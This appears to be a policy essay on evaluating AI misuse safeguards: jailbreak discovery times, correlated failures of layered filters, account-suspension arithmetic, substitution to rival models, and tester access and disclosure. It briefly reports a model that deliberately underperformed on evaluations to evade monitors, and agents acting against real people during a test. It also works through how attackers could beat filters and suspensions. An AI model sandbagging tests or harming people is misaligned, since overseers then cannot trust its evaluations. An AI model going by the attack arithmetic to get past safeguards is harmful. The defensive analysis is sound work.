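The calculation uses the same number of attempts with and without AI. If more people try because a capable assistant is available, it understates the uplift. A developer could correct for this by assuming more attempts once the assistant is available, though that number would be another guess.

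Another premise is that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. The 2025 paper supports this by saying that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That is less convincing now that OpenAI has found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitors, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection. The paper also argues that a model is unlikely to have a goal of its own that involves helping novices build weapons, and this argument still holds up fairly well.

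The most serious difficulty is that a bypass may take very little time. Computer Weekly reports AISI's finding that the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. Davies says that for some models it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This is real progress, but seven hours is less than one working day in a project that takes at least two weeks. In the uplift model, a one-off delay of that size would hardly reduce the risk.

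Novices are presumably slower than AISI's experts, but they could copy a jailbreak that somebody else found. Repairing the filter quickly is a better defence. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers, can get three a day, and takes seven hours to find each jailbreak. If the hypothetical developer meets its aim of blocking each jailbreak after a day, the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks, which take 140 hours to find. If each repair takes two weeks, about as long as Anthropic needed after the Amazon report, the attacker needs only two jailbreaks, which take 14 hours.

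Even this assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak it needs to fix and that the attacker spreads the questions out. Someone who collects all 60 answers on the first day needs only one jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices wouldn't benefit from extra answers on a given day. That is plausible for troubleshooting questions that depend on the previous day's experiment, but not for instructions that an attacker can save.

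### When two layers miss the same cases

A developer could also try to reduce misses by adding layers. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, together they still miss 5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between. With miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses,

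joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two layers that each miss 5%, this is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.43 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5% |

A correlation of 0.43 between the errors of two AI judges is realistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several AI judges and a set of 174 fixed text rules on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Their misses overlapped on 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The misses of the rules and one AI judge overlapped on 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

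This supports combining different kinds of safeguard, but the test conditions favored the rules. Their makers had added rules when some of the test cases exposed gaps, and the rules missed 53% of a set of cases from unfamiliar fields. Also, nobody was trying to evade the rules. An attacker who knows a fixed rule can word an action to avoid it, so errors that are independent in ordinary traffic may not be independent under attack.

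Yang also shows why testing layers one at a time can mislead. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but it caught nothing that any combination of three AI judges had let through. A developer that tested only the rule set would have reported a 20% drop in misses, even though the whole system had not improved.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, old open-weight models, using attackers who knew the defences. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no added safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that, but the test couldn't show that any pair failed independently. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that two safeguards fail independently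 just because they work differently.

False refusals also accumulate across layers. Based on tests of the separate layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack should have refused 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and only a test of the assembled system could reveal it.

### Ten answers and 190 flags

Blocking and account monitoring can support each other even if neither is very good alone. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers from a model whose filter misses 5% of attempts. On average, the attacker has to make about 200 attempts, and the filter flags about 190 of them. A single miss matters less when a project needs many, because account monitoring can use all the attempts flagged along the way.

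If the developer suspends an account at its fifth flag, the attacker needs about 38 accounts:

| Success per attempt | Attempts for ten answers | Flags | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 38 |
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 80% | 12 or 13 | 2 or 3 | Usually 1 |

If each new account takes two days to set up, 38 accounts add about 76 days to the project. The safety case depends on this kind of delay, which requires both the filter and the suspensions. The filter produces the flags that lead to a suspension, and without suspensions a script could make the 200 attempts in an afternoon. Suspension has to be automatic, or at least fast, because a reviewer who reads the flags the next morning would be too late to stop the script.

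In the last row of the table, the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works 80% of the time and gets all ten answers with only two or three flags. The virologist from the earlier example, whose legitimate questions trigger the filter 5% of the time, would reach the five-flag limit after about 100 requests, so this rule would suspend the virologist but not the attacker.

The search for a universal jailbreak normally raises flags too, but an attacker who copies one from a website skips the search.

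The figure of 190 also assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability. Some requests may never get through however often the attacker tries, which would make the project harder than the example suggests. But a wording that works once may work again, which would let the attacker finish more easily and with fewer flags. Red-teamers can check for both effects by trying to get a complete set of answers and recording every flag, instead of reporting only the success rate.

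### What a test of one product leaves out

All of this concerns attackers who keep using the same model. Timm and colleagues warn that someone stopped by one company's safeguards could "shop around" for another model.

Substitution changes the result of the earlier example. Suppose a slightly less capable rival, with no effective safeguards, gives the same attackers an average success rate of 3%. Attackers would switch to the rival, so the safeguards would cut the rate from 3.7% to only 3%, instead of to 1.1%. The developer's safety case also becomes easier to make. If the rival counts as part of the world without the new model, the safeguarded model adds nothing to the risk, even though the total risk is much higher than in the earlier example.

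The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the problem by claiming that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Attackers don't always know which model is weakest, and the weakest safeguards may protect a model that can't do what the attacker wants. But the gap in ability between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Davies reports that open-weight models were also 15 times easier to compromise.

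How defenders use those few months matters as much as the filter that gives them the time. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists preparing society, for example by hardening critical infrastructure, as another way to limit the risk.

Users may gain a dangerous capability from a single product even if it never gives them a forbidden answer. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model on permitted answers and closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on chemical weapons tasks. A filter's miss rate can't capture this risk, because the filter works as intended on every answer.

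### What independent testers can see

The developer writes the safety case and benefits if it succeeds, so outsiders need to check it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute needs for this: a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off, access to fine-tuning, the developer's internal results, enough time before release, and a guarantee that the developer won't log its tests.

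The American testers at CAISI get some of this. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving CAISI models before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that testing will happen in classified environments and that the new agreements build on earlier voluntary ones. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

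Testing a model without safeguards helps estimate what an attacker could achieve if nothing blocked them, but it provides no information about the filter. To evaluate the filter, testers have to attack the finished product, as CAISI did with Fable 5. Neither kind of test covers the account monitoring very well. The developer's own records show how many flags its staff review, how long a ban takes and how often banned users return, but AISI's list doesn't include those figures.

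Testing is also limited by time. AISI's quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its most thorough ones took several weeks. A tester with two weeks before a launch can find a serious weakness but is unlikely to establish that there are none. AISI considered the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that AISI's findings are not binding, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of common standards between the British and American testers. The complaint is reasonable, because a developer can't easily satisfy two different tests, and outsiders can't compare the results. However, identical tests would share the same blind spots.

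Giving evaluators access to an unprotected model creates its own risks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it can resume most of its testing with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring. These risks give developers a better argument than commercial secrecy for hesitating to hand over an unprotected model.

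### How much to publish

The public sees far less evidence than the testers do. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, complains in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* of "remarkably little independent, systematic evidence" on how safeguards perform. Davies says that outsiders struggle to track the state of jailbreaking because system cards, academic papers and social media posts conflict. Developers also leave out useful figures, such as the miss rates of Anthropic's old and new biology classifiers.

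Publishing more would let customers, governments and competitors put pressure on the weakest developers, but it would also help attackers. They could copy a successful attack and use a ranking to choose which product to try first. AISI doesn't reveal its full methods even to the developers it tests.

These arguments are much stronger for attack techniques than for test figures. If a universal jailbreak costs a few hundred dollars to find, attackers have little need for a leaderboard to tell which model is weak. Developers could publish how many hours the testers spent, how skilled they were, how often the grader was wrong, and the false-refusal rate at the same filter setting, without helping anyone repeat an attack. FAR.AI has published its counts and costs but shared the full transcripts of successful attacks only with the companies concerned.

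When researchers find a flaw in software, they normally report it privately, and the details are published after the company has repaired it. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how to adapt this routine to AI safeguards. This is difficult because a software patch can close a flaw permanently, whereas a retrained classifier may block the reported jailbreak but miss its variants. The details could then be dangerous long after the developer has declared the problem solved, so a fixed publication date is harder to justify than it is for software.
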